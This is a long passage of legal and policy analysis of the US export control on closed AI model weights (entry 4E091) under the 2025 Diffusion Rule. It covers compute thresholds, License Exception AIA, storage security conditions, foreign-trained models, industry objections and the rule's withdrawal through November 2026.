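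Foreign availability strongly supports the exclusion for closed models weaker than published ones. If a Brazilian company can download a better model for free, refusing it a license for a worse one does not keep the capability from it. The argument is much weaker when a developer is about to publish a model better than anything already public, because buyers cannot yet get a comparable model elsewhere. Restricting publication at that point would delay access until another developer published an equally good model. BIS valued such delays when it justified controlling closed weights, so its decision not to restrict publication must be justified by the benefits of openness and its general practice.

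One alternative is to make publication depend on testing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach in which developers would decide how openly to release a model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its context. This would address the gap between a closed sale and a worldwide release. But an American requirement would bind only developers within US jurisdiction, so its value would depend on how soon a foreign developer could publish a similar model.

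The US government has continued to treat open-weight models separately. Forkast, a technology news site, reports that a 2026 federal review process for frontier models also excludes them, even when a closed model with the same abilities would be reviewed. The administration has signaled that this could change as the technology advances.

### Where the line would stand in 2026

Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the frontier. Using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

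The lag is longer in some areas. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lag was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, open and closed together, had trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. These figures suggest that if American developers stopped publishing their best models, foreign developers would often publish comparable ones within a year.

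Benchmarks may make the lag look shorter than it is. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that developers of open-weight models are very good at keeping pace on established benchmarks, and that Chinese developers focus on scores slightly more than comparable American companies do. It still calls it surprising that closed models have not pulled further ahead, given their developers' much greater computing power. Because BIS based its test on widely used benchmarks, a published model whose scores overstated its abilities could raise the threshold more than those abilities justified.

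No public estimate appears to put a published model above 10^26 operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, which was published in 2024 and is still one of the largest published models with a disclosed count. More recent open-weight models often use a mixture of experts, which lowers the count. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, published in 2025, uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need more than 330 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach the threshold. But developers do not always disclose these figures, and reinforcement learning can add operations that outsiders cannot easily count.

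If the number "needed" is the number the published model's developer used, the best published models have not raised the threshold, which would still be 10^26 operations. The threshold would be higher if the number is what developers of comparable closed models have used. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind the closed frontier, so they matched the closed models of about September 2025. xAI had released Grok 4 two months before that, and Epoch estimated that its training took 5 × 10^26 operations. If matching Grok 4 takes as much computation as xAI used, the threshold would be at least 5 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would therefore need a license on the first reading but not on the second.

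## What counted as an export and who needed a license

A developer whose model fell under 4E091 needed a license only if it exported the weights, reexported them or transferred them within a foreign country. It could keep the weights on servers in the United States and sell access to foreign customers without a license. If it sent a copy abroad, whether it needed a license depended mainly on where the recipient had its headquarters and how securely the recipient would store the weights.

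### The license requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave regional stability as its main reason for requiring a license worldwide. It also controlled the weights for anti-terrorism reasons, which created a second license requirement for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

An applicant faced a presumption of denial if the end user or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the United States and the 18 allies. BIS argued that even one diversion could do extreme harm, because a terrorist organization that obtained the weights might have permanent access to all of the model's abilities. BIS wanted to check every end user for diversion risk and adequate security, so an applicant would probably have had to satisfy it on both to overcome the presumption.

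BIS controlled weights more strictly than chips. A Brazilian company could receive chips up to its country's quota, but there was no such quota for weights. Even an Indian data-center operator that BIS had vetted and approved as a "validated end user" would have needed an individual license to store covered weights in its own data center in India, and by default BIS would have refused it.

### License Exception AIA

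BIS created one license exception for weights, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), in section 740.27 of the EAR. It was for recipients with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in one of these places:

- Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan
- Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom
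- Canada and the United States

BIS wrote that it chose places whose governments had acted to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. Gibson Dunn points out that the list left out some NATO and EU members, as well as Israel and Singapore. Cyprus, an EU member, was in Country Group D:5 with China and Russia.

Under AIA, a qualifying recipient could store the weights in any country outside Macau and Country Group D:5. A German company could therefore keep them in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not use the exception to keep them in Germany. Section 740.27 sets a condition on the recipient's headquarters but not the exporter's, although Gibson Dunn describes AIA as an exception for exports by companies based in the allied group.

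Exporting weights under AIA required less paperwork than exporting chips. A chip exporter had to obtain a signed certification from the buyer and, for large orders, send it to BIS. BIS did not require a certification for weights, but the exporter had to keep records and make sure that the storage facility met the security conditions.

### Security conditions for storage

A facility had to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of BIS's data-center guidelines, whether or not its operator was a validated end user.

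Paragraph 14 covered the building and its computer systems. The operator had to meet FedRAMP High and nine additional controls from the same federal catalog, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server areas could not have windows. The operator also needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

Paragraph 15 covered cybersecurity, including the dedicated devices and data-flow limits described earlier. The operator had to work out the data rate each connection needed and cap it at that rate. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the connection could offer access only through a narrow, secured API.

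For a two-terabyte file, the six-month limit works out to about 127 kilobytes per second. A token of English text takes roughly four bytes, so a service would reach the limit at about 32,000 tokens per second, enough to serve a little over 600 users at 50 tokens per second each. Most commercial services would have exceeded it, but they already used APIs. The condition would have mattered more for the connections that engineers use to maintain and copy models.

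Paragraph 18, on staff, required the operator to check anyone with unescorted access against US sanctions lists, and to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country. Cyprus is a D:5 country, so the exclusion covered former Cypriot civil servants as well as former Chinese intelligence officers. People who had worked for companies based in Macau or a D:5 country needed additional vetting. The operator also had to run a program to detect insider threats.

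These three paragraphs had the later compliance date of 15 January 2026, so an exporter could apparently have used AIA for the eight months before then without meeting their requirements.

### Foreign employees

BIS relaxed its ordinary deemed export rules for model weights. It exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in the United States or an allied country. It also exempted deemed reexports, in which someone releases technology abroad to a national of a third country. A US developer's London office could therefore give the weights to an Indian engineer on its permanent staff.

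The exemption depended on the employer, not the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a US developer could work with the weights, but an Indian company could not use the exemption for Indian staff at its California branch. The exemption applied only to the regional stability control, so an Iranian or Syrian employee might still have needed a license because of the anti-terrorism control.

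In the preamble explaining the rule, BIS described the exemption as covering anyone "employed by" a qualifying company. The regulation itself is narrower because it uses a definition from elsewhere in the EAR. That definition covers, roughly, people employed for at least a year and long-term contractors who work full time under the company's direction. A summer intern or visiting researcher would probably not qualify.

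It is unclear which review policy would apply if such a person needed a license, because BIS based the presumption of denial on where the end user is headquartered, and an individual has no headquarters. BIS did not explain whether it would look at the intern's nationality or at the company supervising the work.

### Models trained outside the United States

BIS already used foreign direct product rules to claim jurisdiction over many chips made abroad. Section 734.9(l) extended this approach from the chips to the weights that developers train on them. It has four steps:

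1. The weights must match 4E091. The model must be closed, its training must reach the threshold, and none of the exclusions can apply.
2. A plant outside the United States, or a "major component" of one, must have produced the weights. BIS treated chips and servers as major components, which in effect makes a data center a plant.
3. The plant or component must be subject to the EAR and fall under one of nine entries for advanced chips and equipment containing them. It does not matter where the manufacturer made it.
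4. The weights must be going to a destination somewhere in the world. Every export meets this condition.

These steps did not depend on the developer's nationality or on whether it had bought the chips lawfully. If a French company had trained a covered model in France on Nvidia chips, the weights would have come under US jurisdiction. The company would not necessarily have needed a license, however. Like an American company, it could have used License Exception AIA to send the weights to its own secure facility in Brazil.

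A model trained on Nvidia chips stayed under US jurisdiction even if its developer later fine-tuned it on chips outside the nine entries. A developer could avoid section 734.9(l) by using only chips outside those entries from the start. BIS did not specify how much of the training had to be done on covered chips, so a developer that used them for a tenth of the work could not be sure whether those chips had "produced" the weights.

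Gibson Dunn expected few closed models to fall outside this rule, since most advanced chips depend on US technology or software at some stage. The firm thought it was unclear how foreign developers would learn that the US claimed jurisdiction over their models, and whether they would comply with US licensing if they knew.

### Access without transfer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had distinguished between supplying an item and letting someone use it since the early years of cloud computing. In January 2009 it answered a company's questions about renting out computing capacity. BIS later summarized its answer in another letter, saying the service was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because the provider was not "shipping or transmitting" any controlled item to the user.

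The later letter concerned an online store where customers ran software in the cloud without downloading it. According to DeButts (2014), it was the third in a series of opinions clarifying how providers could serve foreign customers without export authorization. Morgan Lewis' *Exporting the Cloud* (2014) warns that some common practices could still bring a provider under the regulations. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) explains that the regulations apply once a provider sends the user a commodity, software or technology.

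The same reasoning applies when someone uses an AI model through an API. The user receives answers but not the weights, so this is not an export under 4E091. Fine-tuning through an API can work the same way. For instance, a customer in India might upload training examples, and the provider would train a customized version of the model and keep the new weights on its own machines.

If an app installs the model on a customer's phone or server, the provider has sent the customer the model file and would need a license or an exception, even if the customer never opens it. A provider that offers the model through an API could still breach other parts of the regulations, for example by serving a prohibited user or returning an answer that contains controlled chip-design data.

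The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed validated end users, under its guidelines for them, to offer foreign customers API access and rent them computing capacity to run models. BIS wrote that it would prohibit these services only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

The distinction between transferring a model's weights and giving access to the model makes sense if the main danger is a permanent copy beyond the developer's control. It is less useful against a user who needs only a few answers, because an API can supply them without transferring the weights. The Commerce Department departed from this distinction in June 2026 by treating access to a model as an export.

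Timewell's column on remote access describes an exemption in section 734.18 of the EAR for encrypted data that the owner does not intentionally store in a D:5 country. The exemption could cover an encrypted backup of the weights in India if nobody there had the key. It would be much harder to rely on for a server in India that ran the model, since the server would normally have to decrypt the weights to use them.

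### Cloud providers that train models for foreign customers

When a customer rents chips from a cloud provider to train a model, the provider is selling a service. The transaction can become an export if the customer then asks for the weights and the provider has to send them across a border.

BIS's earlier guidance left most of the responsibility with the customer. Nixon Peabody (2011) criticized the first two opinions for placing the burden of compliance on users of cloud services instead of providers. According to Timewell, BIS said in 2009 that a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

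The Diffusion Rule also required providers to ask some customers whether they planned to export model weights. This duty came from red flag 28, a new entry on BIS's list of warning signs that a transaction may lead to a violation. BIS expects exporters who see a red flag to investigate before going ahead. Red flag 28 applied if the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the allied group. If the customer did plan to export the weights, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that if the weights were exported without a license, the provider could have aided and abetted the violation.

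BIS described this duty more narrowly in the preamble than in the red flag itself. The preamble refers to cloud providers located in the United States whose customers are US subsidiaries of foreign companies. The red flag has neither limit, so its wording also covers an American provider that deals directly with a foreign company, and it could cover a provider in Japan.

BIS restricted some providers more directly. A company in an allied country that bought chips under AIA had to certify that it would not rent them to customers based outside the allied group for training covered models, unless BIS agreed. Validated end users had to accept a similar limit for themselves, their parent companies and their subsidiaries. An American cloud company with that status would therefore have needed BIS's permission to let such a customer train a covered model, as well as to export the weights. BIS addressed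 remote access to chips again in a 2026 rule.

### Where the rule and its explanation disagree

BIS published the preamble and the regulation in the same document, but they differ on several points that could decide whether an exporter needed a license. The regulation normally prevails, although an exporter might not want to rely on the regulation's wording if BIS had explained the rule differently in the preamble.

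The largest disagreement is over which license applications face a presumption of denial. Under the regulation, this depends on where the end user is headquartered. One passage of the preamble applies the presumption to every application for weights, while another bases it on the destination, with a presumption of approval for allied countries. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, also describes the policy as based on destination. If an Indian company wanted to store weights in London, it would face a presumption of denial under the regulation, but a review based on destination would favor approval.

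Section 734.9(l) refers exporters of foreign-trained weights to the review policy for chips, but that policy covers only a list of items that does not include 4E091. According to the preamble, foreign-trained weights follow the same policy as other covered weights, so the reference to the chip policy was probably a mistake.

The regulation is also less clear about foreign-owned subsidiaries. AIA covers recipients that are "headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered" in an allied country. Under the literal wording, a subsidiary headquartered in Ireland qualifies even if its parent is Chinese. BIS wrote in the preamble that AIA could not be used for a company whose ultimate parent was based outside these countries, which is almost certainly what it intended. The exemption for employees has the same wording and the same problem.

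Under the binding note in the control list, a closed model built on a published one was excluded from the control if the developer added no more than 2.5 × 10^25 training operations or 25 percent, whichever was higher. A developer could therefore add 3 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 and export the closed result without a license. BIS's preamble gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, and Mondaq's summary gives lower limits of 10^25 operations or 10 percent.

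Another note in the control list explains how to count the operations "needed" to match the best published model. The exporter must assume the most efficient published methods, and the number should not fall as algorithms improve. Under these instructions, a closed model would not lose its exclusion merely because training methods had improved. The instructions also make it unlikely that the open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 raised the threshold above 10^26, since developers such as Moonshot AI had published efficient ways to train strong models. BIS omitted the instructions from three other passages describing the test.

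### Five cases

The model in each of these cases is closed, exceeds the threshold, and qualifies for no exclusion. The cases apply the regulation as if BIS had enforced it in full, including the security conditions.

**A US developer copies the weights to its own servers in Ireland.** This is an export, but the developer needs no license under AIA if the facility meets the three security paragraphs. These conditions apply even in allied countries such as Ireland. The regulation's general permission for those countries covers chips and related technology, while weights fall under a separate paragraph that requires a secure facility. The preamble could suggest that the conditions apply only outside allied countries, because it describes storage elsewhere as an additional permission.

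**The developer copies the weights to its own servers in India.** The answer is the same, although India is not on the list, because the recipient is still headquartered in the United States and India is outside Country Group D:5. If the facility did not meet the security conditions, the developer would need a license. The regulation contains no presumption of denial for a US-based end user, but under the preamble one would apply because of the destination. Giving the weights to an Indian company would require a license in any event, with a presumption of denial.

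If a user in India queries a model hosted in the United States, neither the user nor the developer needs a license under 4E091, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. The same would be true if the developer ran the model in Ireland, because it would already have addressed any license requirement for the export when it copied the weights there.

A Chinese company that trains a model in China on US-controlled chips needs a US license to transfer the weights to another Chinese company, even though the file never leaves China. The weights are subject to the EAR under section 734.9(l), and giving them to a new end user is an in-country transfer. AIA is not available, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. The company could use the model itself without a license, since it would not be transferring the weights. If it had trained the model in Malaysia, bringing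 the weights to China would be a reexport and would also require a license.

Suppose a company headquartered in the United Arab Emirates trains a model on a US provider's cloud, in a data center in the United States, and asks for the weights. Renting the chips is not an export, but under red flag 28 the provider should ask about the company's plans before training begins. A provider that was a validated end user would also need BIS's permission for the training. Sending the finished weights to the Emirates is an export that requires a license. The company cannot use license exception AIA because of where it is headquartered, and its license application would face a presumption of denial.

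The provider could leave the weights on its American servers and let the Gulf company use the model through an API, which would not require a license under 4E091. Delivering the weights to the company's subsidiary in the United States would not in itself be an export, unless the subsidiary released them to a foreign national who was not exempt. But BIS used this arrangement in the preamble to illustrate the risk of diversion, since the subsidiary could then send the weights to its parent. The provider would have to ask about that possibility before delivering them.

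## Objections and support from January to May 2025

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, it named closed model weights alongside chips, but the companies and governments that objected concentrated on how many chips each country could buy. Few critics or supporters discussed weights, and those who did usually wrote only a sentence or a paragraph about them in a much longer document.

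The Bureau of Industry and Security had received 67 public comments on the rule by 16 May 2025. The four described here, which were also available elsewhere, are too few to show how many of the 67 addressed 4E091. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99 percent of the US chip industry's revenue, did not mention weights in its 11-page comment. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) devotes half a sentence to them. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes the security of models stored abroad one of its three objectives. Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, criticized the 10^26 threshold in a comment he said he had sent to the bureau.

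Neither Anthropic nor Kanan estimated the cost of complying with the weights control or discussed how it would affect foreign staff and cloud hosting.

### Objections to the chip limits

Nvidia had the most sales at stake. According to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025), the company had more than 80 percent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI. In a statement on its website, Nvidia called the rule misguided and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. It also complained that the rule covered technology already found in gaming computers. Nvidia objected to government control over how companies design and sell chips, computers and "even software", but did not mention model weights.

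The Semiconductor Industry Association objected most strongly to the country quotas. Luxembourg received the same quota as India, and one large cloud company could use up a country's entire quota. The association expected companies to apply early and request more chips than they needed, partly to block rivals.

The association also warned that a separate BIS rule from January 2025 would cause officials to count the same chips several times. That rule presumed that many unfinished advanced chips were meant for data centers. A chip might pass through several countries as different companies made, packaged and tested it, and each transfer would use up part of a quota. In its example, chips with 900,000 units of processing performance used up 2.7 million units of quota.

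Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, set out the company's position on the rule on 27 February 2025 in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. As quoted in Globes' *Microsoft* (2025), he asked the new administration to abolish the second tier of countries and the quotas, but to keep the security standards and the restrictions on how customers used AI. The security standards included the conditions for storing weights abroad, so this revision could have left that part of the weights control in place.

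The Information Technology Industry Council had already objected to a draft in December 2024. It joined the Semiconductor Industry Association and three other trade groups in signing SIIA's *AI Export Control IFR Coalition Letter* (2024), which urged the Biden administration to reconsider the draft and work with industry on a replacement.

### Objections to listing weights

Oracle, which sells cloud services, made the most direct attack on the weights control. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, wrote about a leaked draft several weeks before BIS released the rule. Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, called controls on large language models "the most absurd idea of all". He gave several reasons:

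- Hostile governments and groups can do a great deal of harm without the most advanced models.
- Rival countries can train their own models, using data from their surveillance systems.
- Researchers are finding ways to build advanced models with much less data and computation.
- The draft exempted open-source models, so a developer could free a controlled model by publishing it.

Glueck also cited a study by the policy research organization RAND, which found that the language models of the time gave no meaningful advantage to people planning a large biological attack. He added that an attacker would still have to obtain materials and equipment, which governments can monitor.

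The RAND finding is weak evidence against 4E091 because BIS aimed the control at future models, and Glueck accepted that later models might provide a meaningful advantage. His point about materials is stronger, since a model's advice does not supply a pathogen or a laboratory. But it applies mainly to weapons, and BIS was also worried about cyberattacks and surveillance, which do not require such materials.

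His argument that rivals can train their own models applies only to countries with enough chips, and BIS meant the chip limits to keep the number of such countries small.

Oracle did not press the point in its later posts. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) agreed that the United States must control chips used abroad to develop frontier models with the potential for "artificial general intelligence", a term for AI with broad human-level abilities. A month later, in *America Last*, Glueck (2025) attacked the final rule at length but did not object to the control on weights. He wrote that American industry did not oppose greater export controls in this area, and asked the government to withdraw the rule and propose a new one.

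In its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (20 March 2025), the technology trade association TechNet asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to remove the distinction between open and closed models. BIS could have done that by dropping the control on closed weights or by extending it to published ones. TechNet probably meant the first, because it also asked for targeted controls in place of broad restrictions.

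Kanan objected that more computation does not necessarily make a model dangerous and that better methods would reduce the amount needed. He proposed regulating high-risk uses instead, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates software used as a medical device. That approach works best when the regulator can identify the product and its user. An export control on weights applies to general-purpose models, whose recipients may hide their intentions, and US regulators have little power over how a foreign company uses its copy.

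Kanan also warned that the rules could hold back small companies and academic researchers. Few of them could reach the threshold, however, and he acknowledged that he had barely any computing power himself.

### Developers of closed models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and keeps their weights private, strongly supported the rule. On 29 April it asked the administration to preserve and strengthen the rule, and to apply "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". It did not say which weights it meant, or mention 4E091 or 10^26 operations.

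The changes Anthropic proposed all concerned chips and enforcement. It wanted to let countries with good security move to a better tier, and to give BIS more money. It also asked BIS to lower the limit on small orders that didn't need a license, because it thought smugglers might exploit the exception. The existing limit let a buyer in a second-tier country receive about 1,700 H100 chips, which cost roughly $40 million, without a license.

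Anthropic supported the rule even though it would have needed a license or an exception to send covered weights abroad. The burden would probably have been modest, since Anthropic could still have sold access to Claude through an API and stored the weights in secure facilities in most countries. It also had something to gain from the chip quotas. Anthropic wrote that a chip shortage was limiting American developers, and limits on foreign buyers could leave more chips for companies building in the United States.

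In March 2025, OpenAI and Google commented on the rule in submissions to the White House on its planned AI strategy. OpenAI proposed keeping three tiers of countries but admitting more countries to the top one. Google argued that the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud providers. Meta's interest was different because it published the weights of its Llama models, so the control probably didn't cover them.

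### The case for securing weights abroad

In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*, the White House said that the United States should not move AI offshore, that the world's AI should run "on American rails", and that companies and foreign governments should help set security standards. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*, said the policy would protect national security without stifling innovation and took account of allies' desire to share in AI's benefits. Both statements were about the rule as a whole.

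IAPS made a more specific case for protecting weights, calling their theft a potential "compute shortcut" for adversaries. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take 100,000 H100s about a month at the rate assumed earlier. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the model's two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer used to train it.

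This argument supports strict security wherever developers keep weights, including in the United States. 4E091 could require such security only when a developer sent the weights abroad. It might still have reduced the risk of theft by encouraging developers to store fewer copies overseas, where American authorities have less power to investigate, but a thief could have obtained the same weights by breaking into a developer's American servers.

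### Lost markets and Chinese suppliers

The most common objection to the rule was that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to China. Smith called the rule a gift to China's AI sector. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed to Alibaba, which was expanding its cloud business abroad, and Huawei, which had opened a data center in Egypt and released an Arabic language model. The association warned that customers who switched would design American products out of their systems.

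Glueck argued that Chinese suppliers did not need equally good chips, because a customer could make up the difference by using more chips. Anthropic replied that Chinese companies could not make enough chips and that their chips used too much power. By its figures, Nvidia's GB200 performed 2,500 trillion operations per second and drew 1,200 watts, while Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 780 trillion and drew 750 watts. A customer replacing 1,000 GB200s would therefore need about 3,200 of Huawei's chips and twice as much electricity.

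That would be expensive but possible, especially with a Chinese government subsidy. The harder question was whether Huawei could supply the chips. Anthropic wrote that only about 20 percent of Huawei's leading Ascend 910B chips were free of defects, and that this share had not improved since 2020. But IAPS cited reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made enough components for a million Ascend 910Cs despite sanctions. Even if China used most of these chips itself, Huawei might have had some to export.

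Opponents and supporters of the rule both cited DeepSeek's R1 as evidence. In February, Glueck wrote that DeepSeek had reportedly used lower-performance chips and better training methods to build a current model. He expected countries that could not get American technology to adopt systems based on similar models. Anthropic responded that DeepSeek had acquired 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the United States restricted them. It also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones to get the same results.

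These accounts are compatible, because chip controls can raise a developer's costs without preventing it from building a good model. R1 also mattered for the weights control because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so a foreign company could download them instead of asking an American developer for a closed model.

The control on model weights, 4E091, put fewer American sales at risk than the chip quotas did. A data-center company cannot operate without chips, but most customers for a closed model can use it through an API. American developers would mainly have lost customers who insisted on holding the weights themselves, and those customers could have chosen a Chinese model with published weights instead.

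### Allies in the second tier

BIS left many close US partners out of the allied group. Fortune's examples were Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that more than 20 NATO members were in the second tier, although BIS's list put 19 of the 32 members outside the top tier. The association asked BIS to use the country groups already in the EAR. Glueck found it absurd that Israel was in the same tier as Yemen, and noted that the leaked draft had put Poland and Switzerland in the top tier.

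The top tier also excluded 17 of the European Union's 27 members. On the day BIS announced the rule, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about restrictions on chip exports to some member states. They argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, thought the rule would force countries to choose between the United States and China. He warned that this could alienate partners and strengthen China's position in AI (ITIF, 2025).

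An allied country did not necessarily meet BIS's criteria on diversion and shared interests, but those criteria did not explain why Poland had qualified under the draft and not under the final rule. Anthropic suggested letting second-tier countries earn larger quotas by signing anti-smuggling agreements with the United States, an option the rule already included.

The list mattered at least as much for weights as for chips, because second-tier countries had a quota of chips they could import but no similar allowance for weights. But the Commissioners, Fortune and the Semiconductor Industry Association all discussed the list in terms of chips.

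### Haste and consultation

BIS released the rule a week before President Biden left office. Nvidia complained that the administration had drafted it in secret, and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the administration had not formally consulted industry. Glueck objected to the use of an interim final rule, which he considered final in practice. In February he wrote that no AI crisis was too urgent to wait 90 days for a proposed rule and public comments.

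Gibson Dunn answered part of this criticism by describing the rule as the product of a broad interagency process. That process could have tested the security reasoning, but it could not replace asking companies whether the rule would work in practice. Five trade groups had objected to the draft in December, so the administration knew of their concerns, and it made some changes before publication. According to Glueck, the draft would have taken effect 60 days after publication, and the final rule gave exporters 120 days to comply.

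Supporters of the rule worried that a delay would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Anthropic asked the administration to keep the Diffusion Rule and its deadlines in place while considering any changes.

The argument for acting quickly was different for weights than for chips. Foreign buyers could not stockpile models that did not yet exist. But until compliance was due in May, the developers of Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, both released in February, could have sent the weights abroad without a license, and a later rule could not have recalled those copies. This was a reason to control weights early, but it did not require BIS to issue the chip quotas at the same time.

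### The burden on companies

The Semiconductor Industry Association said in its comment that complying with the chip controls would be a large burden. One new license exception covered the manufacture of chips but not their repair. The limit on small orders was fixed in units of processing performance, while some members' products had become almost four times as powerful in two years. At that pace, the limit would fall from 1,700 chips in 2025 to about 425 of their equivalents in 2027. The association also doubted that BIS had the staff to run the system while the federal government was cutting jobs.

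Oracle's main complaint was about data centers. BIS allowed American cloud companies with approval for global operations to place no more than 25 percent of their computing power in second-tier countries, with a maximum of 7 percent in any one country. Glueck divided 25 by 7 and concluded that a provider could serve only three and a half of the 143 countries in that tier. This is true only if the provider places the maximum in each country, since it could serve 25 countries by placing 1 percent in each.

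Glueck's more serious criticism was that FedRAMP High required data centers to be in the United States or under US jurisdiction, so no foreign facility could meet it. He thought it made little sense to apply a standard for sensitive government data to commercial data centers, and warned that doing so would greatly raise costs. These objections were about data centers that received chips, but BIS had set the same standard for facilities storing weights under License Exception AIA.

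If Glueck was right about the location requirement, no company could have used the AIA exception to store weights in an ordinary data center in Ireland or Japan. BIS almost certainly did not intend this, because it created the exception to allow storage abroad. It may have expected foreign facilities to meet only the technical parts of the standard.

Glueck also asked how the rule would treat "sovereign clouds", which governments require to operate under local control, and banks that run cloud services in their own data centers. Covered weights would have raised the same problem, because BIS would probably have refused a license to install a closed American model on a Polish bank's own machines, and access through the developer's servers would not have satisfied a bank that wanted control over the system.

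## The withdrawal, from non-enforcement in May 2025 to removal in November 2026

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule's entry on model weights, 4E091, stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS deleted it in a rule mainly about foreign companies that rent computing power from data centers abroad.

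### Three acts called "rescission"

An agency can announce that it will rescind a rule, or instruct its officials not to enforce it, but neither step changes companies' legal duties. The agency can resume enforcement by withdrawing the instruction. To end the duties, it has to delete or replace the rule's text by publishing a new rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The text of Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), unlike its title, separates the announcement, the instruction to officials, and BIS's plan to publish a Federal Register notice later. Other lawyers were less careful. Swanson's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), written two weeks after the announcement, described the rule as "rescinded", and a National Law Review (2026) article about the November 2026 rule used the same word for the events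 of 2025. A company that relied on these accounts could have concluded that 4E091 was no longer on the control list when it was still there.

### The announcement of May 2025

According to Swanson, BIS justified the withdrawal in its press release by saying that the Diffusion Rule put unnecessary burdens on industry, caused tension with partners it had placed in a second tier, and "stifled American innovation." Chip companies and allied governments had been making these complaints since January, and none is specific to weights. Swanson reports no answer to BIS's original argument that nobody can recover a stolen copy of a model.

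Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, promised "a bold, inclusive strategy" toward trusted countries. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* also quotes him on "keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries." For chips, the department could pursue both aims by dropping the Diffusion Rule, because the 2022 and 2023 restrictions on sales to China remained in force.

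No older control covered weights, so when BIS stopped enforcing 4E091, it gave up the license requirement for China along with the one for Brazil and India. The EAR's general prohibitions still applied to closed weights, including those on exports to certain named companies or for weapons of mass destruction. But a US developer could now send a covered model to an ordinary Chinese company without expecting BIS to act under 4E091. BIS could have kept enforcing the entry only for China and the other arms-embargoed countries.

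### Guidance on training models for Chinese companies

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. One advised exporters on how to detect the diversion of chips, and another concerned chips designed or made in China. The third, a policy statement on training AI models, covered some of the same subjects as the weights control.

The policy statement was based on the "catch-all" controls in the EAR, which can require a license for an item that would not otherwise need one if the exporter knows that it will serve a prohibited purpose. The purposes at issue here were weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. Mondaq's alert on the guidance describes three kinds of transaction that could violate these controls when a company knows that a model will serve one of those purposes:

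- A company exports advanced chips to a cloud provider or anyone else, knowing that the recipient will use them to train a model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country.
- A cloud provider that already has the chips transfers them for such training.
- A US citizen, resident or company provides services that support the training.

BIS also warned foreign companies that it could add them to the Entity List if they trained models for such customers and those models could support these uses. Foreign parties on the list need a license to receive US items.

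Under the Diffusion Rule, a Chinese company that rented Nvidia chips in Japan and trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a license to bring the weights to China, whatever it planned to do with them. Under the policy statement, the need for a license depended on the model's purpose. The chip provider could need one if it knew that a Chinese intelligence service would use the model, even if the training took far fewer than 10^26 operations, but the statement did not forbid the rental if the customer wanted the model for online shopping.

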